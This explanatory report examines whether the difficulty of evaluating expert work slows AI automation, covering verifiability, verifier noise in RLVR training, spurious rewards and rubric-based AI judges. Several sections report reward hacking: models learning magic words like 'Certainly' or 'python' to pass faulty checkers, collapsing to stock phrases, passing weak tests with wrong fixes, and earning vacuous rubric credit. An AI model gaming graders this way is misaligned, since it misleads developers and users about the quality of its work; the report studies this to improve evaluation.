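# Does the difficulty of evaluating expert work slow its automation?

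## What makes expert work hard to evaluate

Expert work is hard to evaluate when nobody can tell quickly, cheaply and reliably whether it was done well. This matters for automation because artificial intelligence (AI) developers train and test their systems by scoring attempts, and because users must decide whether to rely on a system's output. A lawyer's work can be easy to evaluate, as when she confirms that a case cited in an opponent's brief exists, or hard, as when she advises a client whether to accept an offer to settle a lawsuit.

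The effort of checking a piece of work is separate from the effort of doing it. Looking up a legal case takes a minute, and a colleague who doubts the result can repeat the search. Advising a client on whether to settle may take a day of reading, and rereading the advice can't establish that it was right. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now write a fluent settlement memo almost instantly, but the client is no closer to knowing whether to follow it. Looking up a case is a *checkable task*, meaning that a grader can score the result quickly, cheaply and reliably. A grader is any person, program or model that scores a piece of work. Advising on settlement is *judgment-heavy work*, because its quality depends on weighing considerations that no agreed test can resolve.

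Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, similarly sorted legal tasks by whether they have a clear correct answer and whether the grader can see the relevant information. Sorting enquiries by area of law does well on both counts, but drafting a court filing does not, since reasonable lawyers pursue different strategies. The division isn't clean, though. Redacting documents is usually routine, yet in one case the parties fought over how much to black out until a court ordered one of them to restore the relevant passages. They also observed that the tasks whose automation would change the profession most are the hardest to evaluate, and so the most prone to inflated claims.

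### Wei's claim and his five conditions

In July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He added that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. His reasoning starts from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training reinforces the ones that score well. A developer who can check answers can build an environment for this training. Wei listed five conditions that make a task suitable, and the lawyer's two tasks differ greatly in how well they meet them.

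| Wei's condition | Does the cited case exist? | Should the client settle? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good answer is | Met: the court records contain the case or they don't | Not met: competent lawyers differ, and much depends on the client's appetite for risk |
| Fast: checking takes seconds | Met, with a legal database | Not met: a verdict may take years |
| Scalable: a grader can check many answers at once | Met: a script can look up thousands | Not met: each file needs hours of an experienced litigator's time |
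| Low noise: the score tracks quality closely | Mostly met: databases have gaps | Not met: good advice can precede a bad verdict |
| Continuous reward: a grader can rank many answers to one problem | Not met for a single citation, though the share of real citations in a brief gives a graded score | Partly met: money is a graded measure, but the client can act on only one piece of advice |

Noise in outcomes makes expert work harder to evaluate than it may seem. Suppose a client has a 60 percent chance of winning $1 million at trial, the trial costs $100,000 win or lose, and the other side offers $400,000 to settle. Going to trial is worth $500,000 on average, so a lawyer should advise a client who can bear the risk to refuse the offer. Four times in ten, that client will lose, pay the costs and have reason to resent the advice. A grader who scored lawyers by verdicts alone would need about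 two hundred trials, at the usual statistical thresholds, to tell a lawyer whose "60 percent" cases win 60 percent of the time from one whose "60 percent" cases win half the time.

Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, gave a shorter list (quoted in Willison, 2025). He considers verifiability the best predictor of what AI will learn, because it determines how far a system can "practice". The practice environment must allow fresh starts, permit many attempts and reward each one automatically. The first requirement is not on Wei's list, and lawsuits don't meet it because nobody can rerun one from the day of the offer.

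Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare AI models, provide limited evidence for Wei's claim. He points out that most are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them. But he also observes that a benchmark failing his first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so the sample contains few hard-to-check tasks and can't show how AI fares on them. Easy checking also doesn't guarantee quick success. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) tested language models on formatting legal citations by the rules of the Bluebook, the standard American manual. The models corrected typos well but were not reliable enough at the citations to replace a careful human. That result doesn't refute Wei, who expected AI to solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions within the next few years, because those years are not yet up. A check makes training possible, but someone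 still has to build the check and pay for the training.

People can also make a task easier to check by preparing for it in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics contest and a thorough set of tests for a program. Once these exist, each check takes almost no work. Alperen Keles, whose writing on verification Wei recommends, points out that two programmers would not write exactly the same tests for the same system, so choosing what to check already requires judgment.

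*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much work is hard to evaluate. The researchers had a language model score 17,951 tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations for how feasible it would be to train AI on them by reinforcement learning. On the roughly 10,000 tasks that need no physical work, ease of verification averaged 5.2 out of 10, the second-lowest of eight features. Only the variety of the work scored lower. According to the paper, a language model can speed up the digital work of physicists, editors and writers, among others, but a developer would find that work hard to turn into a training environment. The ranking deserves some caution. The model had no answer key, and the similar scores from two other models show consistency rather than accuracy. The index also weights its eight features equally, so a task that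 nobody could verify would lose only an eighth of the available points for it, which is far too lenient if Wei is right.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Hopes of delegating hard work to AI often rest on a belief that checking work is generally easier than producing it. Computer scientists have a similar idea about NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most of them believe that some of these problems are very hard to solve, just as a password is easy to test but hard to guess. But NP excludes problems whose solutions are hard to check, so it offers no evidence about those.

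Sceptics in AI safety have a counterexample to the claim that checking work is easier than producing it. Writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running, is trivial, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

A checker can reject work that is too hard to evaluate. Someone who asks for a program that halts, and receives one too tangled to follow, can send it back and ask for one that clearly halts. The producer can also attach evidence that makes the work easier to check. As the software newsletter Computer Things explains, a programmer who claims that a program halts can state how many steps it takes, and the checker can then run it for that many steps to see whether it stops.

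Sceptics reply that this works only while the checker can recognise what she doesn't understand. A producer who is trying to pass the check rather than do the job will look for work that seems clear but isn't. Training can push an AI system towards such work without any malice, because it reinforces whatever scores well. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one partly because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every error. Defenders of checking respond that a flaw is easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out, so a second AI system could do the searching. This helps, but fixing the confirmed flaws doesn't establish that none remain.

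John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, took the argument beyond computer science in a 2024 essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He traced most of his disagreements with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to a belief he attributed to Christiano, that checking is easy. Wentworth wrote that he couldn't verify a proof that a given refrigerator was the best one for him, because he doesn't understand his own long-term values well enough to see whether the proof had assumed the right ones. Some commenters objected that a buyer with limited time only needs a fridge that is good enough, and that civilisation depends on this sort of delegation. Others thought the fridge a poor comparison with NP, since choosing one is not a well-defined computational problem.

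Both objections are reasonable, and together they narrow the dispute. Checking work takes less effort than producing it when the producer can attach evidence that the checker understands. A lawyer can demand a link to the court record for every citation. She can also demand the reasoning behind a settlement memo, but that evidence won't fully settle the decision.

### Four sources of difficulty

Expert work is sometimes hard to evaluate because there is **no agreed standard**. Two senior litigators can read the same file and recommend opposite courses because one gives more weight to the danger of losing. Neither has made a mistake, and more data about the case would not make them agree.

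For other kinds of expert work, a standard exists but few people can apply it, and **expert time is scarce**. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic theory around this scarcity. In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while limited human time and slow feedback keep the cost of verifying it high. They add that automation may shrink the supply of people who can check the work, because people learn to judge senior work by doing junior work, which firms automate early.

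**Late outcomes** make evaluation slow. Wei's example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but researchers would need years to evaluate. A developer who waits years for a model's score may have retired the model by the time the score arrives. The alternative is a proxy outcome, an early measurement that stands in for the result that matters, but it is useful only to the extent that it predicts that result.

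Waiting does not reveal what the other choice would have produced, the **missing counterfactual**. If a client settles a lawsuit, there is no verdict to compare with the offer. Wentworth describes a hundred workers who each build one part of an expensive product that any single bad part would ruin. If the product fails, a worker can't tell whether his own part was sound without a large investigation, even in hindsight. Experiments over many cases can estimate what the alternative would have produced on average, but they can't show whether a particular client should have refused a particular offer.

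Settlement advice has all four of these problems. Some are easier to solve than others. For instance, a shortage of expert hours can be solved with money, but paying experts won't make them agree about what good advice is.

### From hard grading to slow automation

Difficulty in grading could slow automation in three ways. The most discussed is its effect on training. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model generates many answers, and training reinforces those that pass an automatic check. Without such a check, developers must use ratings from people or other models, which give a weaker signal of what good work is.

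Developers struggle to improve an ability they can't measure, and buyers struggle to trust it, which can also slow automation. Even the choice of scoring rule matters. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), for example, separates legal benchmarks that give partial credit from those that require an answer to meet every criterion. Poor measurement slows automation when it leads a firm to leave a capable system unused, but it may also lead a firm to buy a poor system, which doesn't slow automation.

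The last route is the checking cost, the time and money people need to decide whether they can rely on AI work. Catalini and his co-authors think it explains why the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which users can check in seconds. But in their theory, competition pushes firms to deploy work unchecked when checking would take a lot of time or money, so automation may be careless rather than slow.

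Progress on one route doesn't necessarily help with the others. For example, a model might learn good legal judgment from training on mathematics and code, but a client would still have to pay someone to check whether its advice was sound.

### Delay or limit

The difficulty of evaluating expert work could delay automation, so that AI reaches a given standard of judgment-heavy work later than it would have with good graders, or limit it, so that some of this work stays with people however long developers persist. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) derives conditions under which an economy ends up partly or fully automated as AI systems learn from data. Even on the path to full automation, the share of tasks that people perform eventually falls only as a power law in time. For example, if the share were inversely proportional to the years elapsed and people did half of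 all tasks after ten years, they would do a quarter after twenty and an eighth after forty. Someone watching for a few years late in that process could easily mistake the slow decline for a permanent limit.

Three positions are worth testing against the evidence.

One view is that the difficulty of grading expert work limits how far it can be automated. Catalini et al. come close to this view when they argue that society's capacity for verification limits how much value it can get from AI, although they think investment could raise that limit. If this view is right, performance on judgment-heavy work should level off while performance on checkable work keeps improving, and better graders should not be available at any practical price.

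On this view, the difficulty of grading only delays automation. Judgment-heavy work lags, but the lag shrinks as developers write rubrics (lists of weighted criteria for scoring an answer), improve AI judges and collect data on outcomes. Wei's answer keys are a simple example of this process.

*Grading matters little.* On this view, skill learned on checkable tasks carries over to the rest, and slow adoption has other causes. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, leans this way in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He gave a 90 percent chance that within ten years AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center". He admitted some "fundamental uncertainty" about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, but said that Anthropic already saw "substantial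 generalization from things that verify to things that don't". Amodei has a commercial interest in being right, but he also sees the systems up close.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that more work is verifiable than it appears, once one considers the parts of a task and then their combination. In the settlement memo, a grader could check the deadlines, precedents and damages calculations. That leaves the weighing of one consideration against another. The three positions differ over how much of the lawyer's work consists of this weighing and whether AI can learn it without a grader.

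## Training from automatic checks, and what an unreliable check costs

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has driven much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and code, and it depends on a grader that works. The term comes from Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular in 2025. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, reports that most open reasoning models are still trained this way.

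### How a check changes a model

A round of training has four steps, which Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out as follows. The model writes several answers to the same problem. A checker, meaning an automatic grader, gives each answer a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training program then works out each answer's *advantage*, a measure of how much better it scored than the rest of its group. Finally, the program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one become less likely. The most popular version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), uses this formula:

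advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each passing answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing answer's is −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Every word in an answer gets the same advantage, so if an answer reached the right result despite a mistake halfway through, training reinforces the mistake too.

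If all eight answers pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Rad and his co-authors calculate that a model learns fastest from problems it solves about half the time, and that it can't learn from a problem it never solves, because there is no success to reinforce. The same problem can arise in expert work. A senior lawyer may be right to rate every competent settlement memo "acceptable", but a model couldn't learn from her ratings which memo was best.

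An automatic checker also tends to use information that the model doesn't have, such as the answer key in contest mathematics. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* points out that without the key, checking an answer is almost as hard as solving the problem. Many "verifiable" problems are therefore ones that somebody has already solved. There is no answer key for a question like whether a client should settle a lawsuit.

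### The price of random error

Suppose a checker passes bad answers with probability *a* and fails good answers with probability *b*, and the model gets a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A good answer then gets an average reward of 1 − *b* and a bad answer gets *a*, so the gap between them is 1 − *a* − *b*. A perfect checker has a gap of 1. A checker with a gap of zero passes good and bad answers equally often, so its rewards don't distinguish between them. If the gap is negative, bad answers get more reward on average, and the model is trained to give them.

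Averaging the rewards of *n* answers reduces their random scatter only by a factor of √*n*, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many graded answers. The number needed therefore grows roughly as 1 / (1 − *a* − *b*)². Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, proved an upper bound of this form for an older kind of reinforcement learning, assuming that the error rates are known and the program corrects for them.

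If *a* and *b* are both 0.1, the gap is 0.8 and training needs about 1.6 times as many samples as with a perfect checker. If both are 0.3, the gap is 0.4 and training needs about 6 times as many. Rad and colleagues predict a smaller increase, with a gap of 0.5 requiring about twice as many training steps rather than four times. Their calculation follows the average update and ignores random variation in which answers the model samples, so it is more accurate when groups are large.

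When a check costs a fraction of a cent, needing six times as many is only a nuisance. It's a serious problem when each check takes an expert's time or depends on a real outcome. Suppose a grader passes a lawyer's advice to go to trial whenever the client wins, and clients win 60 percent of the time when the advice was sound and 50 percent when it wasn't. Then *b* is 0.4, *a* is 0.5 and the gap is only 0.1. Each sample would require a trial, and training would need about a hundred times as many samples as with a perfect grader.

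Rad and colleagues tested their theory on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba. They trained it on about 10,000 Python programming problems while flipping the checker's verdicts at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of a separate set of problems on its first attempt.

| Passes bad answers (*a*) | Fails good answers (*b*) | Gap | Samples needed, by the formula | Problems solved after training |
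|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1× | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2× | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 11× | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 11× | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | No number is enough | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | More samples do harm | 0.16% |

The model improved whenever the gap was clearly positive, and it lost nearly all its ability when the gap was slightly negative. At the same gap, passing bad answers did more damage than failing good ones. All the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so they don't show whether the noisy ones would have caught up with more training. In theory they should, unless developers penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point, as they often do. Gupta and Joshi point out that with this penalty, a weaker signal leaves the model at a lower final accuracy however long it trains.

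In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found that training tolerated more verifier errors. They trained the larger Qwen3 8B on 374 basic Python problems and reversed every verdict in some groups. The model's average score stayed within about one point of normal when they reversed up to 20 percent of groups and within about two points at 30 percent, but dropped substantially at 40 percent.

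Noise that reverses a whole group's verdicts is unusually easy to tolerate, though, because it exactly reverses the group's advantages. As long as most groups are intact, the average update still points the right way. Reversing 10 percent of whole groups lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.891, while reversing 10 percent of verdicts one answer at a time lowered it to 0.864. The researchers used only 90 test problems, and their margins of error allow for larger losses.

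A more realistic test in the same paper is less encouraging. The researchers asked a language model to predict which tests each program would pass, instead of running the programs. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The lower score was still well above the 0.487 that Qwen3 8B scored before training. These were single runs and the two graders differed in several ways, so the comparison can't show which of the graders' faults mattered.

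### Random rewards and wrong answer keys

Some experiments in 2025 seemed to show that the checker hardly mattered. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. A random reward has a gap of zero, so by the reasoning above it should have taught the model nothing.

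The choice of base model, the model the researchers started from, explains much of the result. Gupta and Joshi note that two other model families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse with the same random rewards. Researchers have offered two main explanations for why Qwen was different.

*Spurious Rewards* argues that GRPO can strengthen a model's existing habits even when the rewards carry no information, because of a feature called clipping. To keep training stable, clipping limits how much one update can raise the probability of a word, and the limit is proportional to the word's current probability. Words that the model already favours can therefore gain more than words it rarely uses. Qwen already had a useful habit of working through mathematics by writing code. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share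 of answers using code rose from about 65 percent to over 90 percent with uninformative rewards.

The other explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly 54.6 percent of the time, while Llama3.1-8B did so 3.8 percent of the time. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's rate fell to zero. The researchers then generated fresh arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Training on these with correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards did not reliably improve it, and reversed rewards quickly made it worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) later found signs of memorised answers in the newer Qwen3-8B too, but not in Llama or OLMo.

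The cause of these gains is still disputed. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping is too weak to explain them, and they found gains from random rewards in Llama and in QwQ, another family of reasoning models. They also tested mainly on MATH-500, but Llama seems to have memorised little of it, so memory is a poor explanation for Llama's gains. Even if random rewards can draw out something a model can already do, the tests on fresh problems give no reason to think they can teach it something new.

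The *Spurious Rewards* experiments also raised Qwen's scores by training it on answers that were supposed to be wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked the dataset in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that 16.4 percent of these answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise the right answer in an unfamiliar form. After they removed these, the model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than it did when trained on correct answers. It scored about the same when rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Using random numbers as the answer key made the model worse than it had been before training.

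Zhu and Kang also studied errors that people had made. BIRD is a widely used dataset for turning plain English questions, which are often ambiguous, into database queries. They checked 600 of its examples by hand and found mistakes in 372. Models trained on the original examples were 5 to 12 percent less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. This experiment is closer to expert work than the ones on arithmetic and contest problems, because the mistakes came from people interpreting unclear requests rather than being randomly generated by researchers.

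Some wrong answers in an answer key do more harm than others, partly because a model can only learn from answers it gives. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong labels that the model never produces, which only waste a problem, from wrong labels that it sometimes produces, which training then reinforces. A model's own common mistakes are therefore especially harmful in an answer key. The random numbers in Zhu and Kang's experiment don't fit this explanation well, since they did the most damage. Perhaps the only answers that passed were lucky guesses, so the model learned to guess.

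Models vary a lot in how much bad grading they can tolerate. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), researchers replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with up to 70 percent of the answers replaced. Llama got worse at 50 percent, as did Qwen on problems about graphs. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar contrast in an experiment by Lv and colleagues. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72 percent on MATH-500 with 40 percent of its rewards flipped, against 76 percent with none flipped, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 percent. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. Claims that RLVR tolerates bad grading are therefore based mostly on one family of models, usually doing mathematics.

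### Errors that a model can exploit

The formula for the effect of noise assumes that errors are random. Suppose a senior lawyer grades settlement memos late at night and sometimes misreads one. These errors don't depend on what the memo says, so they cancel out over enough memos. If she also favours memos that sound confident, that error is systematic. It depends on a feature of the work, so grading more memos won't remove it. A model trained on her grades would learn to sound confident, and would do so more reliably with more training.

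This is an example of *reward hacking*, which means getting a higher score from a grader without doing better work. If the model exploits the grader's flaw by chance often enough, training reinforces the behavior.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted systematic errors in a checker to see how they affected training. They trained two small models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They could compute the correct answers, so they could always measure a model's true performance. One version of the checker passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another passed any answer containing "python".

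Accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent with "Certainly" and fell to 0.6 percent with "python", compared with 85.6 percent under a sound checker. The results differed because of what the model wrote after each word. After "Certainly!", it usually did the sum properly, and it stopped improving only because nearly every answer was now passing, which left no differences within a group to learn from. When it wrote "python", it followed the word with something that looked like code and a made-up output.

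Measuring a checker's error rate in advance would not have predicted these results. In another version, the checker accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one, and the model's accuracy levelled off. The researchers then made the checker accept near misses on one side only. This stricter checker made fewer errors at the start of training, but the final results were worse, apparently because the model learned to aim for the side the checker accepted.

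Wrongly rejecting good answers did less harm, even when the checker rejected many of them. When it rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then kept improving at arithmetic.

Real checkers can reject correct answers and accept incorrect ones. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of incorrect ones. If these errors were random, training with the rule-based checker would take about 1.2 times as many samples as training with a perfect one, and training with the language model about 4 times as many.

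However, the language model's errors probably aren't random, which would make the formula too optimistic. Models can learn to exploit flaws in AI judges and in rubrics. In another study from the survey, Zhao and colleagues trained a model against an AI judge that tended to approve answers opening with a stock phrase. Eventually 94 percent of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

Even for code, the standard example of a checkable task, automatic checks can be exploited. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker found incorrect fixes that still passed the tests for 28.5 percent of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real software repairs. A flaw like this doesn't always ruin training, because the model may never find it. In a separate experiment, weak tests inflated the rewards during training by about 8 points but made almost no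 difference to the model's performance on new problems.

Developers can repair some of the damage by using a better checker part of the time. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker on every tenth step was mostly enough when the fault had only stalled progress. When the fault had caused a collapse, they needed it on every second step, and the model usually learned to do the sums but kept using the magic word. Gupta and Joshi found no remedy that researchers had shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together. A perfect checker is easy to get for arithmetic. The nearest equivalent for settlement advice is a panel of experienced litigators, who are expensive, may disagree, and may also be swayed by a memo's confident tone.

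## Rubrics and AI judges as substitute graders

A developer who can't afford a panel of litigators can write a rubric listing what the panel would look for and have an AI judge, a language model used as a grader, score each answer against it. The developer can then use that score in training instead of the pass-or-fail result of an automatic check.

### How a rubric produces a score

Experts can write a rubric's criteria, a language model can generate them, or experts can correct a model's draft. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, reports that language models now write most of the criteria. One reason is cost, since training usually needs a separate rubric for each question and a training set may contain 20,000 questions.

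Each criterion has a weight. The judge usually marks it as met or not met, and the answer's score is the share of the available weight that it earns:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

The table shows how two memos score on a five-item rubric in the earlier example, where a client is offered $400,000 to settle a case worth $500,000 on average at trial. The weights come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for "pitfalls", which are mistakes that an answer earns points for avoiding.

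| Criterion | Weight | Thorough memo that advises accepting | Short memo that advises refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates that a trial is worth $500,000 on average | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Advises refusing the offer if the client can bear the risk | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains that the client has a 40 percent chance of losing and paying $100,000 | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Mentions that the other side may raise its offer | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
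| Doesn't promise that the client will win | 0.9 | Met | Met |
| **Score** | 3.9 available | 2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74 | 2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74 |

The two memos get the same score, although one gives the wrong advice, so training would reinforce both equally. Gunjal and colleagues tried an alternative, which is to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single mark out of ten. The judge might then penalise the wrong advice more heavily, but the developer can no longer see how each criterion affected the mark.

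### What training on rubrics has achieved

*Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from the data company Scale AI, showed that this kind of training could work. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 science questions. Stronger models wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini graded responses against the rubric. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same model with GPT-4o-mini scoring responses out of ten without a rubric.

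The best rubric version, which used the single overall mark, achieved relative gains over this baseline of up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and up to 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of that gain may come from learning what this judge tends to score highly. The GPQA-Diamond gain doesn't have this problem.

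A smaller experiment on HealthBench helps to show where the improvement came from. When the judge had neither a rubric nor a reference answer, the trained model scored 23.9 percent. Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7 percent, and giving it a rubric written without one raised it to 32.0 percent. With a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer, the score was 35.9 percent, about the same as with physicians' rubrics (34.8 percent). A rubric alone therefore helped about as much as a reference answer, which is encouraging for work that has no reference answers.

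*CoCA* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) repeated this training on the newer Qwen3-8B. The model's average over seven medical and science tests rose from 55.3 to 60.3. It gained 10.8 points on new medical questions with the same kind of rubric, but only 1.8 and 1.9 points on two tests with fixed answers, MedQA and GPQA-Diamond. Either the model mostly learned to satisfy rubrics, or it learned to write fuller answers, which a multiple-choice test can't detect. The paper's own refinement, which assigns the credit for each criterion to the relevant words of the answer, added a further 4.2 percent on average.

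A developer can also try to improve the rubrics by keeping only criteria on which several models agree. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each propose 20 to 30 criteria for each of 5,166 prompts. A fourth model kept those that all three had proposed. The judge then scored the answer on each criterion as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1), so a model that padded its answer with guesses would lose points for the wrong ones.

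Qwen3-4B's score on a harder subset of HealthBench rose from 6.3 to 39.0. Rubrics from any one of the three models raised it only to between 24 and 26. Requiring the models to agree on criteria raised it to 32.7, adding three-way marking raised it to 36.4, and breaking ties by comparing answers in pairs accounted for the remaining gain. Two medical experts rated 99.3 percent of the agreed criteria as clinically relevant, compared with about 86 percent of one model's criteria, but they looked at only 17 questions.

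Results on other tests were mixed. The score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 42.0 to 59.4, but accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, fell from 76.4 to 71.8, and the score on a test of following instructions fell by more than 12 points. Three models can also make the same mistake, and the method discards any good criterion that only one of them proposed. This could be a serious problem in expert work, where a consideration that only one adviser notices may decide the case.

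Experts can save time by teaching an AI judge how to grade instead of grading everything themselves. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment firm Vanguard had experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into a four-item rubric and used it to train a small model to rewrite questions for a search engine.

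Partial credit matters because a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail every attempt in a group of eight 43 percent of the time. With a pass-or-fail reward, only 6.5 percent of groups contained attempts with different rewards. A graded measure of the search results raised that share to 41.4 percent, and adding the rubric raised it to 44.6 percent.

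After training with the rubric, the search engine put a passage containing the answer in its top three results 74.0 percent of the time, compared with 68.0 percent after pass-or-fail training. But searching with the user's original question already achieved 71.9 percent, so the useful gain was about two percentage points. Bansal and colleagues tested general questions with known answers rather than financial questions, and part of the reward depended on those answers. The experiment suggests that 100 expert judgments can improve an automatic check, but not that they can replace one.

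### Credit for work the model didn't do

A rising rubric score can mislead because the judge credits answers for criteria they don't meet, or because the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Their standard of true quality was a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that graded the same answers against the same rubrics. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92 percent of both.

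Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of the model's newly earned credits on the grading criteria that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers therefore poorly predicts its accuracy on answers from a model trained against it.

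The mistakes were of three types, which were about equally common. The judge gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, only implied the required point, or mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. In the settlement example, it might credit a memo with explaining the 40 percent chance of losing $100,000 when the memo says only that litigation is uncertain. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

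A stronger judge costs more to run, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a sign of when to stop training with a weak one. They measured how likely the model was to produce a rubric-guided answer when it couldn't see the rubric. When the judges were weak, this measure stopped improving within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the judges' scores kept rising. Stopping training there avoids the later damage, but the model then learns nothing more.

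Some judges give credit for content that is missing. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, call this "vacuous credit". In their example, someone who has had a stent fitted wants to know how frequently to see a doctor and whether this differs from place to place. To earn the credit, the model has to ask for the patient's location. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

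To find out how common this was, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit 82.0 percent of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8 percent. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, the judges kept the credit 93.1 and 95.0 percent of the time, respectively. The required content made some difference, but a vague answer could usually earn the points without it. When they trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with either judge supplying the reward, its reward rose while its scores from a panel of three stronger models fell.

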